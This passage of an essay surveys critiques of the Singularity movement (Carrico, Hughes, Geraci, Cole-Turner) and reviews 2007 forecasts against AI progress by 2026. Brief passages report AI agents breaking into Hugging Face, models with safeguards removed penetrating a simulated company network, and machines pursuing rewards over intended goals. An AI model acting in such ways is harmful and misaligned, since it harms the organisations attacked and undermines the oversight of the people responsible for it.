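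|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscience, or knowing everything | Superintelligence | Warranted knowledge: beliefs that people have tested together and have good reason to hold | Network security, software that is easy to use |
| Omnipotence, or being able to do anything | Superlongevity: a vastly longer life | Consensual healthcare: treatment that people freely choose when they know the facts | Medical research, access to treatment |
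| Omnibenevolence, or being perfectly good | Superabundance: plenty for everyone | Commonwealth: public investment and private enterprise for the general welfare | Welfare policy, sharing scarce goods |

By 2013 he had widened "superlongevity" to "supercapacitation", which also covered enhancement and the copying of minds into computers.

Carrico wrote, "Technodevelopmental outcomes express politics, they don't circumvent them." A reader's comment on *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* (2007) explains the point more simply. Some enthusiasts expected nanotechnology to end water shortages by letting people cover deserts with solar panels and use the power to desalinate seawater. The reader replied that access to water is mainly a political and economic problem, which better machines would not solve, and that the plan ignored the damage to the deserts and the sea.

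Carrico's scheme fits an optimist like Kurzweil much better than it fits Yudkowsky. Carrico pointed out that God's powers seem to contradict each other, since a being able to do anything could upset what it already knew would happen. But Good and Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean a mind far better than ours, not one that knows everything, so this contradiction does not affect it. The third row of the table, which pairs goodness with abundance, is the weakest, because goodness concerns what someone wants and abundance concerns how much there is. The Singularity Institute most feared a machine with enormous power and no goodness, and Carrico's scheme has no place for such a machine.

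The line between ambition and superlativity is also hard to draw. After the nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones adopted Carrico's idea in *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism*, a reader called Brian asked him at what point a project to build a billion electronic neurons, and then a trillion, would become superlative, and why that would matter. Carrico could reply that he was judging how people talked about a project, not its size. That answers Brian, but it leaves the critic to decide case by case whether someone sounds too hopeful.

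### From futurist talk to rule by experts

Carrico made the political argument in pieces, over several years. Put in order, the steps are:

1. People speak of "technology" as one thing that advances by itself, instead of many techniques that particular people fund, test, regulate and sell.
2. They treat one future as inevitable. Carrico's example was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Enthusiasts took it as a promise that superhuman machines would arrive whether anyone wanted them or not.
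3. That future is so wonderful or so terrible that it excites fantasies of total power and fears of helplessness. People pay less attention to the problems they already have.
4. Choices about technology start to look like technical questions. Ordinary people seem unfit to answer them because they supposedly do not understand how fast things are changing.
5. Experts, companies and officials who already have power make the decisions, and the people who must live with the results have no say.

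Carrico states the last two steps most clearly in a summary for beginners, reprinted in P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*. He suspected that some futurists welcomed the outcome because they disliked democracy, but his argument does not depend on that suspicion.

His alternative came from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. She asked whether the conquest of space had made humanity greater, and argued that science cannot answer such a question. Scientists can help answer it only as citizens, in the same everyday language as everyone else. Carrico concluded that scientists and teachers must explain new technology well enough for the people it affects to judge it, even if this slows the work down. He thought those people should settle their disagreements through political compromise.

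The first two steps are good observations about language. "AI will replace teachers" sounds like a prediction of something no one controls, while "this company wants to sell schools a replacement for teachers" describes a plan that people can dispute. The third and fourth steps are weaker. Frightening predictions about nuclear war brought large numbers of ordinary people into politics, so fear does not always make people leave a subject to experts. Carrico also offered no example of experts taking a decision away from the public because of superlative talk.

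Carrico explained why he spent so much effort on a tiny movement. P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism* quotes him as fearing its "disproportionate and deranging influence" on public debate. His 2013 essay adds that World Bank reports, boardroom presentations and TED talks use a milder version of the same language, and that the extreme version makes its faults easier to see. This broadens the argument but makes it harder to test. If companies already exaggerate to sell things, it is difficult to tell how much harm the transhumanists have added.

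Nick Tarleton, a reader sympathetic to the Singularitarians, thought Carrico was avoiding the main question. If a small group with modest resources could build a general AI, then the first group to succeed might matter more than all the social forces Carrico wanted to discuss. Whether a small group could do it was largely a technical question. Carrico compared such calculations to monks debating how many angels can stand on a pinhead. In replying this way, he assumed that the machines were imaginary, which Tarleton had asked him to show. Another reader had already complained that showing a belief would be dangerous if false does not show that it is false.

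### The October 2007 exchange with Anissimov

Michael Anissimov, who had defended coherent extrapolated volition earlier in 2007, was hurt by the suggestion that his ideas were bad for democracy. He asked what standing Carrico would have to question the result if a majority decided to fund Yudkowsky's kind of AI and molecular nanotechnology. Carrico replied in *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing* (24 October 2007).

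Carrico said he would question it as a citizen with a mind of his own and a right to free speech. He would accept a vote he disagreed with but keep trying to change the result, and in an extreme case he might break the law openly and take the punishment. Anissimov explained in the comments that he only meant that democrats have to live with results they dislike.

Anissimov's main defence was that futurists were trying to win over the public, and that if they succeeded, this would show they had no wish to get around democratic politics. He added that voters would also guide how society used the technology, and that if they rejected it altogether, that would be "another legitimate decision".

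Carrico had never accused Anissimov of secretly opposing democracy, and said he generally believed Anissimov's claim to be a committed democrat. He objected to what he called structural tendencies, meaning the effects a way of talking has regardless of what the speaker intends. Drivers can similarly cause a traffic jam that none of them wants. Carrico thought such tendencies were at least as worrying as open hostility to democracy, because a healthy democracy usually marginalizes its declared enemies.

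The distinction is sound, so Anissimov's good intentions could not settle the matter. But it also means that Carrico needed evidence of effects, and he mostly offered interpretations of texts. Anissimov's promise was weak for a different reason, because Yudkowsky's preferred strategy, in which one group builds the first friendly AI, does not require majority support. Voters cannot reject a machine if they first hear of it after it has taken control.

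Jones doubted that the public support would ever come. In the public opinion studies he knew, people supported nanotechnology for particular purposes such as medicine, but did not generally react well to superlative claims. He worked in the field himself, directing a British project on controlling matter by software. He called it one of the most overtly "Drexlerian" publicly funded research projects in the world, after Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed machines that build things atom by atom.

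Anissimov later helped to start More Right, a website for neoreaction, a right-wing movement that rejects democracy. His change of mind is a reason not to rely on one person's assurances, but it is not evidence that his language in 2007 caused the change.

### Why Carrico rejected a democratic transhumanism too

Hughes objected to the idea that a wiser being should rule. A Singularitarian could answer him by rejecting that idea or by showing that coherent extrapolated volition meant something else. Neither answer would address Carrico's complaint, which was about the effects of futurist language. Hughes also wanted governments to prepare for powerful machine minds, whereas Carrico dismissed hostile superintelligences as "made up non-risks" and told Singularitarians to worry about the malicious software that already existed.

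Carrico and Hughes were friends and agreed on a good deal of practical policy. Both wanted a guaranteed basic income, and in 2005 they defended it on the same conference panel. But Hughes hoped to win the transhumanist movement over to the left, while Carrico thought the movement should not exist. Carrico believed that very few transhumanists shared Hughes's economic views, while most accepted some version of the Singularity. He therefore thought Hughes was presenting a minority's politics as the movement's own and dismissing one of its central beliefs as a fringe interest.

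Carrico also objected to such movements in principle. He argued in *The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (2008) that people who invest themselves in one imagined future tend to give up real political struggles for the politics of a subculture. In his view, they come to identify more with each other and with people who do not yet exist than with neighbours who want something different. He accepted that a persecuted minority may need a politics of identity, but thought technology policy should stay open to everyone it affects. The P2P Foundation published his work with approval but said it would be willing to work with democratic transhumanists.

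One reader of *A Superlative Schema* (2007), the blog version of Carrico's scheme, pointed out that vegetarians also hope their ideas will sweep the world. Carrico, a vegetarian himself, answered that people are vegetarians for many different reasons, and that he would not want one kind of vegetarian to prevail over the others. His answer is a fair warning about movements that claim to know where history is going, but a poor reason to reject a loose coalition like the one Hughes wanted, because democracies depend on people who organise around a future they would like to see.

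### Cannon's objection

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, was one of Carrico's more generous critics. In *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude*, Cannon (2008) said Carrico was better acquainted with transhumanism than any other opponent he knew of. In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, Cannon (2009) agreed that superlativity was nonsensical and did practical harm, but denied that transhumanism depended on it.

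Carrico argued that transhumanists who wanted only better medicine, better software and fairer access agreed with millions of other people and had no need of a movement. He considered anything they wanted beyond that superlative. He used the first part of this argument against Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist who had published a defence of superlativity. When Prisco wrote that the future could be beautiful or ugly and would be what people made of it, Carrico replied on the IEET website that hardly anyone on earth would disagree.

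Cannon thought there was a third possibility. Some religious people believe in gods who are still developing and who have none of the absolute powers in Carrico's scheme, yet these believers are not ordinary humanists. Similarly, a transhumanist can hope for people to become much more capable without expecting perfection, and still want something beyond Carrico's programme of universal healthcare and free choice. The claim that every transhumanist must be superlative is therefore false.

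Cannon also argued that some ideologies are powerful because of the features Carrico called cult-like, and that religious feeling would move people whom "eloquent moderation" would not. Carrico could have agreed, since this was why he was worried.

### The forecasts, nineteen years later

In October 2007, Carrico predicted that in twenty years people would still find "Robot Gods" on the science fiction shelves. He thought it absurd to expect majorities to endorse the particular hopes of Yudkowsky or Drexler. Of the two, he expected only Drexler to be remembered.

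Anissimov expected funding and support for both general AI and Drexler's nanotechnology to grow over the same two decades. He wrote that one or both could be real "by 2030 or so".

Carrico's main prediction has ten months left and is still literally correct, since nobody has built a superintelligence. But AI has long been more than science fiction. More than a billion people use it, and in November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, in October 2026. Carrico was also wrong about Yudkowsky, whose warnings now reach a far larger public than in 2007.

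In 2007 an anonymous reader asked Carrico and his supporters what would justify serious work on AI safety. The suggestions included an AI that could solve major open problems in mathematics with proofs people could understand. A commenter who usually took Carrico's side conceded that this and the other examples would be "pretty interesting developments". By that standard, serious work on AI safety is now justified.

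Anissimov was right about funding for AI. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. No one has yet built the machine he had in mind, which would be as capable as a person and able to improve itself without programmers. Decrypt reported that people at Google DeepMind still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes in October. His date of 2030 remains possible for AI, but Drexler's nanotechnology has progressed far less.

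He wrongly imagined that a majority would decide to pay for general AI. Companies and their investors made most of the decisions, and no electorate ever voted on whether to build it. He had also hoped that not too many people would take self-improving AI seriously, because each new project would make a disaster more likely, so by his own reasoning it is bad news that his forecast came true.

### What remains of the political argument

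Carrico's technical scepticism has proved wrong. In 2013 he wrote that the brain is more like a gland than a computer, and that better chips were no more likely to produce a superintelligence soon than a growing heap of sand or abacuses. Computing power turned out to be one of the main sources of progress in AI. Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of one of its latest models to organisational investment and more computing power.

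His contrast between real malicious software and imaginary AI dangers no longer holds either. The UK AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), reported that two OpenAI models broke into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards and provided no active defenders, but the models worked without human help. Studying malware, which Carrico recommended instead of studying AI, now includes studying AI.

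This badly weakens the third step of his argument. Talk about powerful AI can distract people from their real problems only if powerful AI is not one of those problems. It can still distract people from other problems, such as access to healthcare, but so can any important subject.

His claim that technology does not bypass politics has proved much more accurate. He was "absolutely certain" that if anything like these machines ever came, it would be through many small struggles over everyday questions. A good deal has happened that way. California, for instance, is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and the court will have to consider what safeguards a company owes the public. Carrico went too far when he added that abstract arguments years in advance would not clarify any of these struggles. Yudkowsky, for example, worried long ago about machines that pursue a reward instead of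 what it stands for, a fault that researchers now measure.

The warning about inevitability is also still useful. In the November 2026 dispute over human control, some Anthropic employees reportedly expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their own work affects whether that happens, so calling it a prediction leaves out their part in the choice.

Experts know more than the public about how fast AI is improving. Todd found that they had forecast its progress better, though their forecasts were also too slow. But the public does know something about AI. In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026), 91% of the company's responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults, yet the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether to build the machine or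 who should own it. Arendt's point applies to those decisions even for people who don't share Carrico's doubts about AI.

Carrico's claim that superlative language itself favours elites has the least support. MIRI talks about superintelligence and human extinction as dramatically as anyone, and it uses that language to ask governments to stop the AI companies and to persuade the public to demand this. The companies use some of the same words to raise money. To show that the language itself tends to favour elites, Carrico would have needed to compare public decisions made when people talked this way with those made when they did not.

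## In what sense belief in the Singularity is religious

Carrico, who matched futurist hopes with the powers of God, was one of many critics to compare belief in the Singularity with religion. Those critics have meant at least four different things:

- The ideas descend from Christian beliefs about the end of the world. A historian could support this by tracing who read whom, or by finding shared details so odd that two groups would hardly have invented them separately.
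- The story has the same structure, in which a sudden break turns a miserable present into a perfect future. Anyone can check this by comparing the texts.
- The belief serves the same psychological needs, such as comfort in the face of death. Surveys could test whether people with those needs are more likely to believe.
- People believe without good evidence. To show this, a critic has to examine the arguments about machines.

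A belief can have any of these features without the rest. Johannes Kepler was looking for God's design when he worked out how the planets move, and observations confirmed his results. A patient may long for a treatment to work, but the longing is not evidence for or against the treatment. A gambler who thinks a number is due to come up has no good evidence, but nobody would call him religious for it.

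### Where the ideas came from

Hughes thought these hopes were much older than computers. In his 2012 history, he argued that religious people had long expected a better society and a longer life to arrive together, and that Enlightenment thinkers proposed to achieve both through science. Francis Bacon's novel *New Atlantis* (1626) described scientists who tried to restore youth and make new species. Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin thought people would eventually conquer death. In a March 2010 essay, Hughes added that most Enlightenment thinkers had turned the Christian belief that history must end in God's kingdom into a belief that progress was inevitable, even though science supports only uncertainty about it.

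Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, argued for a closer link. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, used "Apocalyptic AI" as a name for the popular science of Moravec, Kurzweil and a few others. These writers promised that machines would soon far surpass people, and that people could live forever by "uploading" their minds, which means copying them into computers. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list four elements that he thought these books had borrowed from ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation:

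1. The world has two opposed sides. In the ancient texts they are good and evil, and in the modern books they are mind and body, or machine and biology.
2. The present state of the world makes people feel alienated. The ancient writers saw good people suffering, while Moravec complained that brains learn slowly and then die.
3. A new world will put an end to this. God establishes a kingdom, or thinking machines spread across the universe.
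4. People will need purified bodies to live there. God gives them glorified, angelic ones, or they upload their minds.

The two kinds of text also share a more unusual detail, a paradise on earth that comes before the final transformation. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old creation. Moravec expected robots to provide an earthly paradise before machines displaced biological life altogether. A shared detail like this is better evidence of borrowing than a shared hope for a better world. But Moravec's order of events has a simpler explanation, because people would have to find robots useful before robots could become powerful enough to replace them.

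Geraci's best evidence came from Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in rocks, trees and manufactured things. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. Some people prayed to a golden automaton built for a celebration of Emperor Hirohito's accession in 1928. If Western writers promise an escape from the body, and Japanese writers more often treat the robot as a companion with a spirit, then religious background probably affects what people expect of machines. The comparison is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci wrote that the subject needed much more data.

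Hughes's own research makes it harder to prove that belief in the Singularity descends directly from Christianity. He found the same kind of story across the world and over several thousand years. In the Buddhist scriptures about Maitreya, the coming Buddha, an apocalyptic war so disgusts people that they build a civilisation in which they live for thousands of years and marry at about 500. If people in other traditions could come up with such a story, Moravec could have done so without borrowing from Revelation.

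The Singularity also has secular origins. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling, and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. Adams later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't depend on theology either. But *Making AI Inevitable* also mentions a possible direct link to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who expected humanity to unite with God at an "Omega Point". The futurist John Smart has often compared his own version of the Singularity with Teilhard's. The religious part of the idea's origins is much clearer for some believers than for others.

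Geraci thought the predictions mattered because they affected public debate and research funding, whether or not they were plausible. He did not argue that they were false. In his survey, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with a circulation of more than 385,000, published a special report on the Singularity. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003. About 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on Singularity University's first graduate programme.

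This is good evidence that many influential people had met the ideas, but weaker evidence that they believed them. Most contributors to the *Spectrum* report were sceptical. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Influence also doesn't show that an idea is religious, since Congress listens to people with purely economic aims too.

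### Kurzweil and the Rapture

Ronald Cole-Turner, who teaches theology at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, looked for parallels among living Christians instead of ancient ones. *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, whose 1970 bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* set out a timetable for the end of the world. Lindsey thought that everything could happen within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. First Jesus would take believers up into the air and give them new bodies. Seven years of tribulation under the Antichrist would follow, then Christ's thousand-year reign. Finally Christ would take apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them as a new heaven and earth.

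Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs and expected the Singularity at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence would spread outwards and reorganise "dumb" matter until the whole universe could think. Kurzweil also discussed Smart's idea that civilisations might then create a new universe and leave this one, which reminded Cole-Turner of the Rapture.

Cole-Turner found that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expected great changes to begin within a generation and to come in distinct stages that people could know in advance. They disagreed mainly about the role of humans. Lindsey thought people could do almost nothing to affect the outcome, while Kurzweil thought human technology would start the process. Cole-Turner warned against making too much of this difference, because in Kurzweil's account superhuman intelligence takes over once it exists. Lindsey's God is there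 from the beginning, whereas Kurzweil's godlike intelligence appears at the end. Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when an interviewer asked him whether God exists.

The resemblance is real, but the three shared features are not unique to religion. A doctor who tells a patient how a disease will develop also describes distinct stages that she knows in advance and that will occur within a generation. The strength of the resemblance also depends on which writers one compares. Cole-Turner discussed two other popular Christian writers, Rick Warren, who thought it futile to speculate about the date of Christ's return, and Rob Bell, who thought people could help God to renew this world. Someone who compared Warren with Yudkowsky would find much less in common.

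Cole-Turner's comparison is most useful for understanding missed dates. The first Christians expected the dead to rise within a few decades. When they did not, later generations kept the faith but changed the details. Lindsey's forty years ended in 1988. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman machine, although he had allowed until 2030. Changing a date is not in itself irrational, because scientists also correct a theory's details without giving it up. It becomes a bad sign when no result could persuade the person to abandon the prediction.

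### What Singularitarians reply

In 2012 Hughes quoted a list of replies from Wikipedia and guessed that a Singularitarian had added it. Whoever wrote the list conceded that the Singularity and the Rapture had some similarities but thought the differences were crucial. Four of the replies are especially important, though they do not fit every Singularitarian equally well.

- *Naturalism.* Nobody in this dispute expects help from outside nature, and a superintelligent machine would have to obey the laws of physics. This is an important difference from Lindsey. It does not remove the likeness of structure, because revolutionary communists also rejected the supernatural and Hughes still counted them as millennialists.
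- *Uncertain outcome.* Yudkowsky and Vinge both thought that the Singularity could end in disaster. Kurzweil mentioned the dangers too, but he called the Singularity our "destiny".
- *Dependence on human action.* Yudkowsky believed that the first programmers' choices would decide the result. Kurzweil insisted that progress had continued at the same pace through wars, plagues and depressions. In any case, many religious people also think that human action matters, including Christians who believe they must reform the world before Christ returns.
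- *No privilege for insiders.* Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would count everyone alive, whether or not they had believed in it. Hughes replied that most Singularitarians expected to be among the lucky, well-connected people who merged with the machines. He gave no survey evidence for "most", but some authors certainly wrote as if early adopters would do best.

The list defends Yudkowsky's version well but Kurzweil's poorly. Critics often took their evidence from Kurzweil, who was more famous, so their conclusions do not necessarily apply to the Singularity Institute.

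### Hughes's kinds of millennialism

A more careful comparison has to distinguish kinds of belief. Hughes gave the fullest classification in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, a chapter of the 2008 volume in which Yudkowsky argued for friendly AI. Hughes defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced with a perfect one. He took the first three categories in the table from Christian theology and added others based on which leaders people follow and what ending they expect.

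| Kind | How the perfect world comes | Some of Hughes's examples | Bias he warned against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premillennial | Things get much worse first, and people cannot change the timing | Lindsey's readers; Marxists waiting for capitalism to run its course | Fatalism |
| Amillennial | A movement or institution is already bringing it | The Catholic Church; foreign admirers of Stalin and Mao | None in particular |
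| Post-millennial | People have to achieve something first | Christian campaigners against slavery and alcohol; Leninists | None in particular |
| Messianic | A particular leader or movement brings it | Followers of Osama bin Laden | Belief that one person, group or project has a unique historical role |
| Utopian | History leads to it inevitably | Enlightenment believers in progress | Too much optimism |
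| Apocalyptic | A cataclysm comes, perhaps with nothing better afterwards | People who feared plagues, asteroids or environmental ruin | Too much pessimism |

The categories overlap, so one person can belong in several. Hughes thought that all four biases led people to underestimate what they could achieve together through politics. People who find politics too slow or uncertain may then show "a readiness to embrace authoritarian leadership" in the hope of quick and decisive action. They may also divide everyone into friends and enemies of the great event, and come to see a mistaken ally as worse than an open opponent. Hughes used this argument to connect the religious comparison with his later charge of technocratic absolutism, and supported it with extreme cases such as Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. Such cases show that millennial belief can lead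 to authoritarianism and violence, but not how often it does.

Hughes called Kurzweil "uniformly utopian". He also noted that Kurzweil, like most Singularitarians, described technology as advancing regardless of what people do, a view close to the fatalist bias. Kurzweil took the comparison to religion lightly and included a picture of himself holding a street prophet's sign in *The Singularity Is Near*.

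Moravec expected robots to grow so different from us that they might no longer be compatible with the old Earth. He wrote that anything unable to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", with its materials and useful thoughts put to other purposes. Hughes saw this as damnation for late adopters and paradise for the elect. The parallel is incomplete, because Lindsey's God condemns people for refusing to believe, whereas Moravec's slow humans lose a competition without having done anything wrong.

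Joy was Hughes's main example of the apocalyptic kind. He agreed with Kurzweil about which technologies were coming and roughly when, and disagreed only about the outcome. In 2005 they jointly condemned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they thought terrorists could use as a recipe, and called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences. A year later a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to make a vaccine against that strain, so the secrecy Joy and Kurzweil wanted might have delayed the kind of defence they were asking for.

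The printed chapter does not mention the Singularity Institute, but in 2012 Hughes wrote that he had classed Yudkowsky and the institute as the "messianic" version of Singularitarianism. He also called their "semi-monastic" attempt to build a protective machine a form of magical thinking. The word "messianic" suits the strategy that Yudkowsky defended in 2008, in which one small group builds the machine that decides everyone's future. Hughes acknowledged that particular people sometimes do have a unique role in history, such as Gandhi, Einstein and Hitler. Whether a small group could decide everyone's future depends on how AI develops.

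### The nuclear-war test

Hughes thought some fears of the end of the world were rational. He distinguished fear of nuclear war, which he called "an all-too-real possibility", from fear of an event that somebody has prophesied. People were right to be afraid during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Nuclear weapons can inspire both kinds of fear. Lindsey thought biblical warnings of fire and brimstone foretold a nuclear war. A reader who accepted his timetable could save a few souls before the end but could not prevent the war. Someone who feared the missiles because of what physicists and generals said could support a treaty, a telephone line between the two governments or a change in how officers authorised a launch.

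The first part of the test is therefore whether anyone can describe a way the disaster could happen that fits what we know about the world. The second is whether fear of it leads people to practical measures that could fail and be improved, or to certainty and a search for a magical rescue.

Hughes used the Millennium Bug as his example of fear put to good use. Older computer programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have behaved as if it were 1900. Some people bought guns and generators, while others trained hundreds of thousands of engineers to read and correct forty-year-old code. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars. The day passed quietly, and many analysts thought the repairs had prevented serious failures. Hughes accepted that the spending might not have been ideal. He also thought fear could lead people to spend money on the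 wrong danger. He believed the US government had concentrated on bioterrorism when pandemic influenza was more likely.

The Singularity Institute did fairly well on the first part of the test. Yudkowsky described how a machine with badly chosen goals could kill people, in steps that others could criticize. The institute did worse on the second part, because nobody knew how to build friendly AI and it put little effort into public measures that might have helped if the attempt failed. Still, Yudkowsky made a reasoned case for friendly AI and often warned that it could fail, which is unlike magical thinking.

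The institute, now MIRI, has since turned to governments while keeping most of its old premises. People can therefore abandon the strategy Hughes diagnosed as messianic and still believe in superintelligence. His warning about pessimism could still apply to MIRI, but he wrote that a realistic assessment may give good reasons for great pessimism, so MIRI's pessimism alone doesn't prove that the warning applies.

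By 2013 Hughes himself accepted much of the forecast, writing in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) that the IEET found rapid advances in AI and related technologies plausible. He thought the millennialist beliefs around the Singularity led people to overestimate the chance of a sudden takeoff, and he expected the effects to build up gradually, which would make them easier for democracies to control. He may have been right about the pace, but he explained why people overestimated the chance of a sudden takeoff before showing that they did.

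### Death, hope and professed religion

Several writers have suggested that the Singularity appeals to people who are afraid to die. The technology writer Kevin Kelly observed that most predictions of electronic transcendence fall within the predictor's expected lifetime. This looks like wishful thinking about dates, though people may also find it easier to imagine their own century than a later one.

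Geraci borrowed the term "authentic fake" from the historian of religions David Chidester for a practice that is not a genuine religion but serves the same functions, giving people a community, a purpose and a sense of something greater than themselves. This definition is broad enough that it could also include a football club. Geraci had better evidence in Moravec's books, where Moravec lamented the knowledge lost at each death and expected future machines to recreate the dead in detail.

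*The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) describes a survey by the sociologist William Bainbridge of 430 people, about a hundred of them transhumanists. A third of the agnostics and atheists supported the idea of uploading, compared with 10% to 20% of firm believers in God. This difference could arise because uploading serves as a substitute for heaven or because many believers think a machine cannot have a soul, and the survey results do not show which explanation is right.

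Most members of the World Transhumanist Association rejected religion for themselves. Of the more than 1,100 who answered its surveys in 2004 and 2005, 62% described themselves as secular, 24% as religious or spiritual, and 14% chose neither or did not know. In the 2007 survey, according to Hughes, about two-thirds were atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-theist, and a third had some kind of religion or spirituality. That third included Christians (8% of all respondents), people who called themselves spiritual (5%), Buddhists (4%) and religious humanists (2%).

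More than nine in ten members surveyed in 2007 expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. Even if everyone who disagreed was religious, at least two-thirds of the religious members must have agreed. In a 2012 poll of 818 people that the IEET published, 81.4% said they were not religious and 9.5% were Christian.

These figures refute the idea that most transhumanists are secretly traditional believers, but few critics have claimed this. They cannot show whether the Singularity serves as a religion for people who identify as atheists. They also describe transhumanists in general, many of whom did not expect a Singularity. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) reported that almost a third of respondents to the 2007 survey thought new technology would cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds took this to mean that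 they expected dreadful results, but "cataclysmic" can also mean very sudden.

The comparison with the Rapture depends on a sudden break, and even supporters of Singularitarianism disagree about whether to expect one. In the 2013 poll of IEET readers, only 52% of supporters expected such a change by 2050, along with 31% of non-supporters. Support was higher among radical leftists (58%) than among everyone else (45%), and Hughes suggested that the idea of a sudden rupture had long attracted the revolutionary left.

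Some transhumanists are openly religious. Mormons founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in Utah in 2006, and Hughes considered it the most successful attempt to combine transhumanism with a traditional faith. Its members interpret the Singularity in light of Mormon prophecies of the Millennium. In a 2006 document, they wrote that resurrection might be a ceremony people perform for each other, and compared it with using science to extend life indefinitely. They also wanted to "review and mitigate associated risks". The association had 120 members at the end of 2010, of whom 77% belonged to the main Mormon church and the same share believed in God (Mormon Transhumanist Association 2011).

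Lincoln Cannon, then president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, welcomed the comparison with religion that most Singularitarians resented. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, called Hughes's chapter excellent. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, rejected blind faith, religious or secular, in a good outcome and recommended a practical faith that people can work for good results by reducing the risks. But he did not necessarily consider himself a Singularitarian. His case shows that a religious transhumanist can be more cautious about the Singularity than an atheist like Kurzweil.

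Way of the Future is a clearer example of a religion about AI. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded it in California in 2015 as a church devoted to a godhead based on AI. Yudkowsky, by contrast, did not want people to treat a machine as a god. Levandowski's church shows that someone can worship a future machine, but it is not evidence that people who think such a machine would kill them do the same.

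### Belief and evidence in 2026

The charge that people believe in the Singularity without evidence is separate from this history and psychology, and the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues made it most directly. Bringsjord (2011) argued that belief in the Singularity met neither empiricist nor rationalist standards, and was therefore "a religious view of the lowest order" or not worth taking seriously. He and his colleagues thought the evidence from machines built to communicate in ordinary language counted against the Singularity.

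Events have reversed that evidence. People now talk to AI in ordinary language every day, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The sceptics' timetables have also fared badly. Most contributors to the 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* report accepted that a computer could in principle equal the brain, but almost all of them thought this was centuries away at the earliest. A person who expects machines to surpass people in most intellectual work within a few decades now has plenty of evidence.

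A forecast can come true by luck, so its coming true would not show that people were justified in believing it in 2007. The early Singularitarians had I. J. Good's argument, the trend in computer chips, and the example of the human brain, which shows that matter can think. These were good reasons to take the possibility seriously, but not to be confident in a particular year.

Fisher and Severini call the view that technology will inevitably transform humanity "strong" and the view that it probably will "weak". Bostrom held the weak view, provided that current trends continued and superintelligence was possible. Progress since 2007 has strengthened the case for both conditions. But successful models can't prove that the transformation is inevitable, because a war, a chip shortage or a treaty could still prevent it.

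Progress in AI has given very little support to Kurzweil's larger promises. It does not show that a copy of someone's mind would be the same person, that a machine could bring back the dead, that intelligence will fill the universe, or that the outcome will be good. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are evidence that capable machines can behave badly, which supports Yudkowsky's fears more than Kurzweil's hopes. The evidence on whether AI has begun to improve itself at a runaway pace is still mixed.

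Some critics still argue from the resemblance alone. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* calls superintelligence "a quasi-magical entity" and places AI warnings beside a list of dates on which people expected the world to end. Such a list is a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts a date, but it is a poor guide to whether humanity can become extinct, because nobody would survive to add the correct prediction. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more careful suggestion that religious stories may unconsciously distort experts' estimates and lead them to exaggerate the danger from AI compared with other dangers. This could be true, but such stories could also make people dismiss a real danger because it sounds religious. To find out which bias is stronger, one has to examine the evidence about AI.

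Belief that the Singularity is inevitable can also help produce its own evidence. Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would drive people towards superhuman machines, because whoever built them first had so much to gain. Fisher and Severini point out that people who accept this have a reason to race. If a company builds powerful AI because it assumes somebody else will if it doesn't, its success confirms the forecast without showing that anybody had to build it.

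## Whether extinction risk justifies emergency powers

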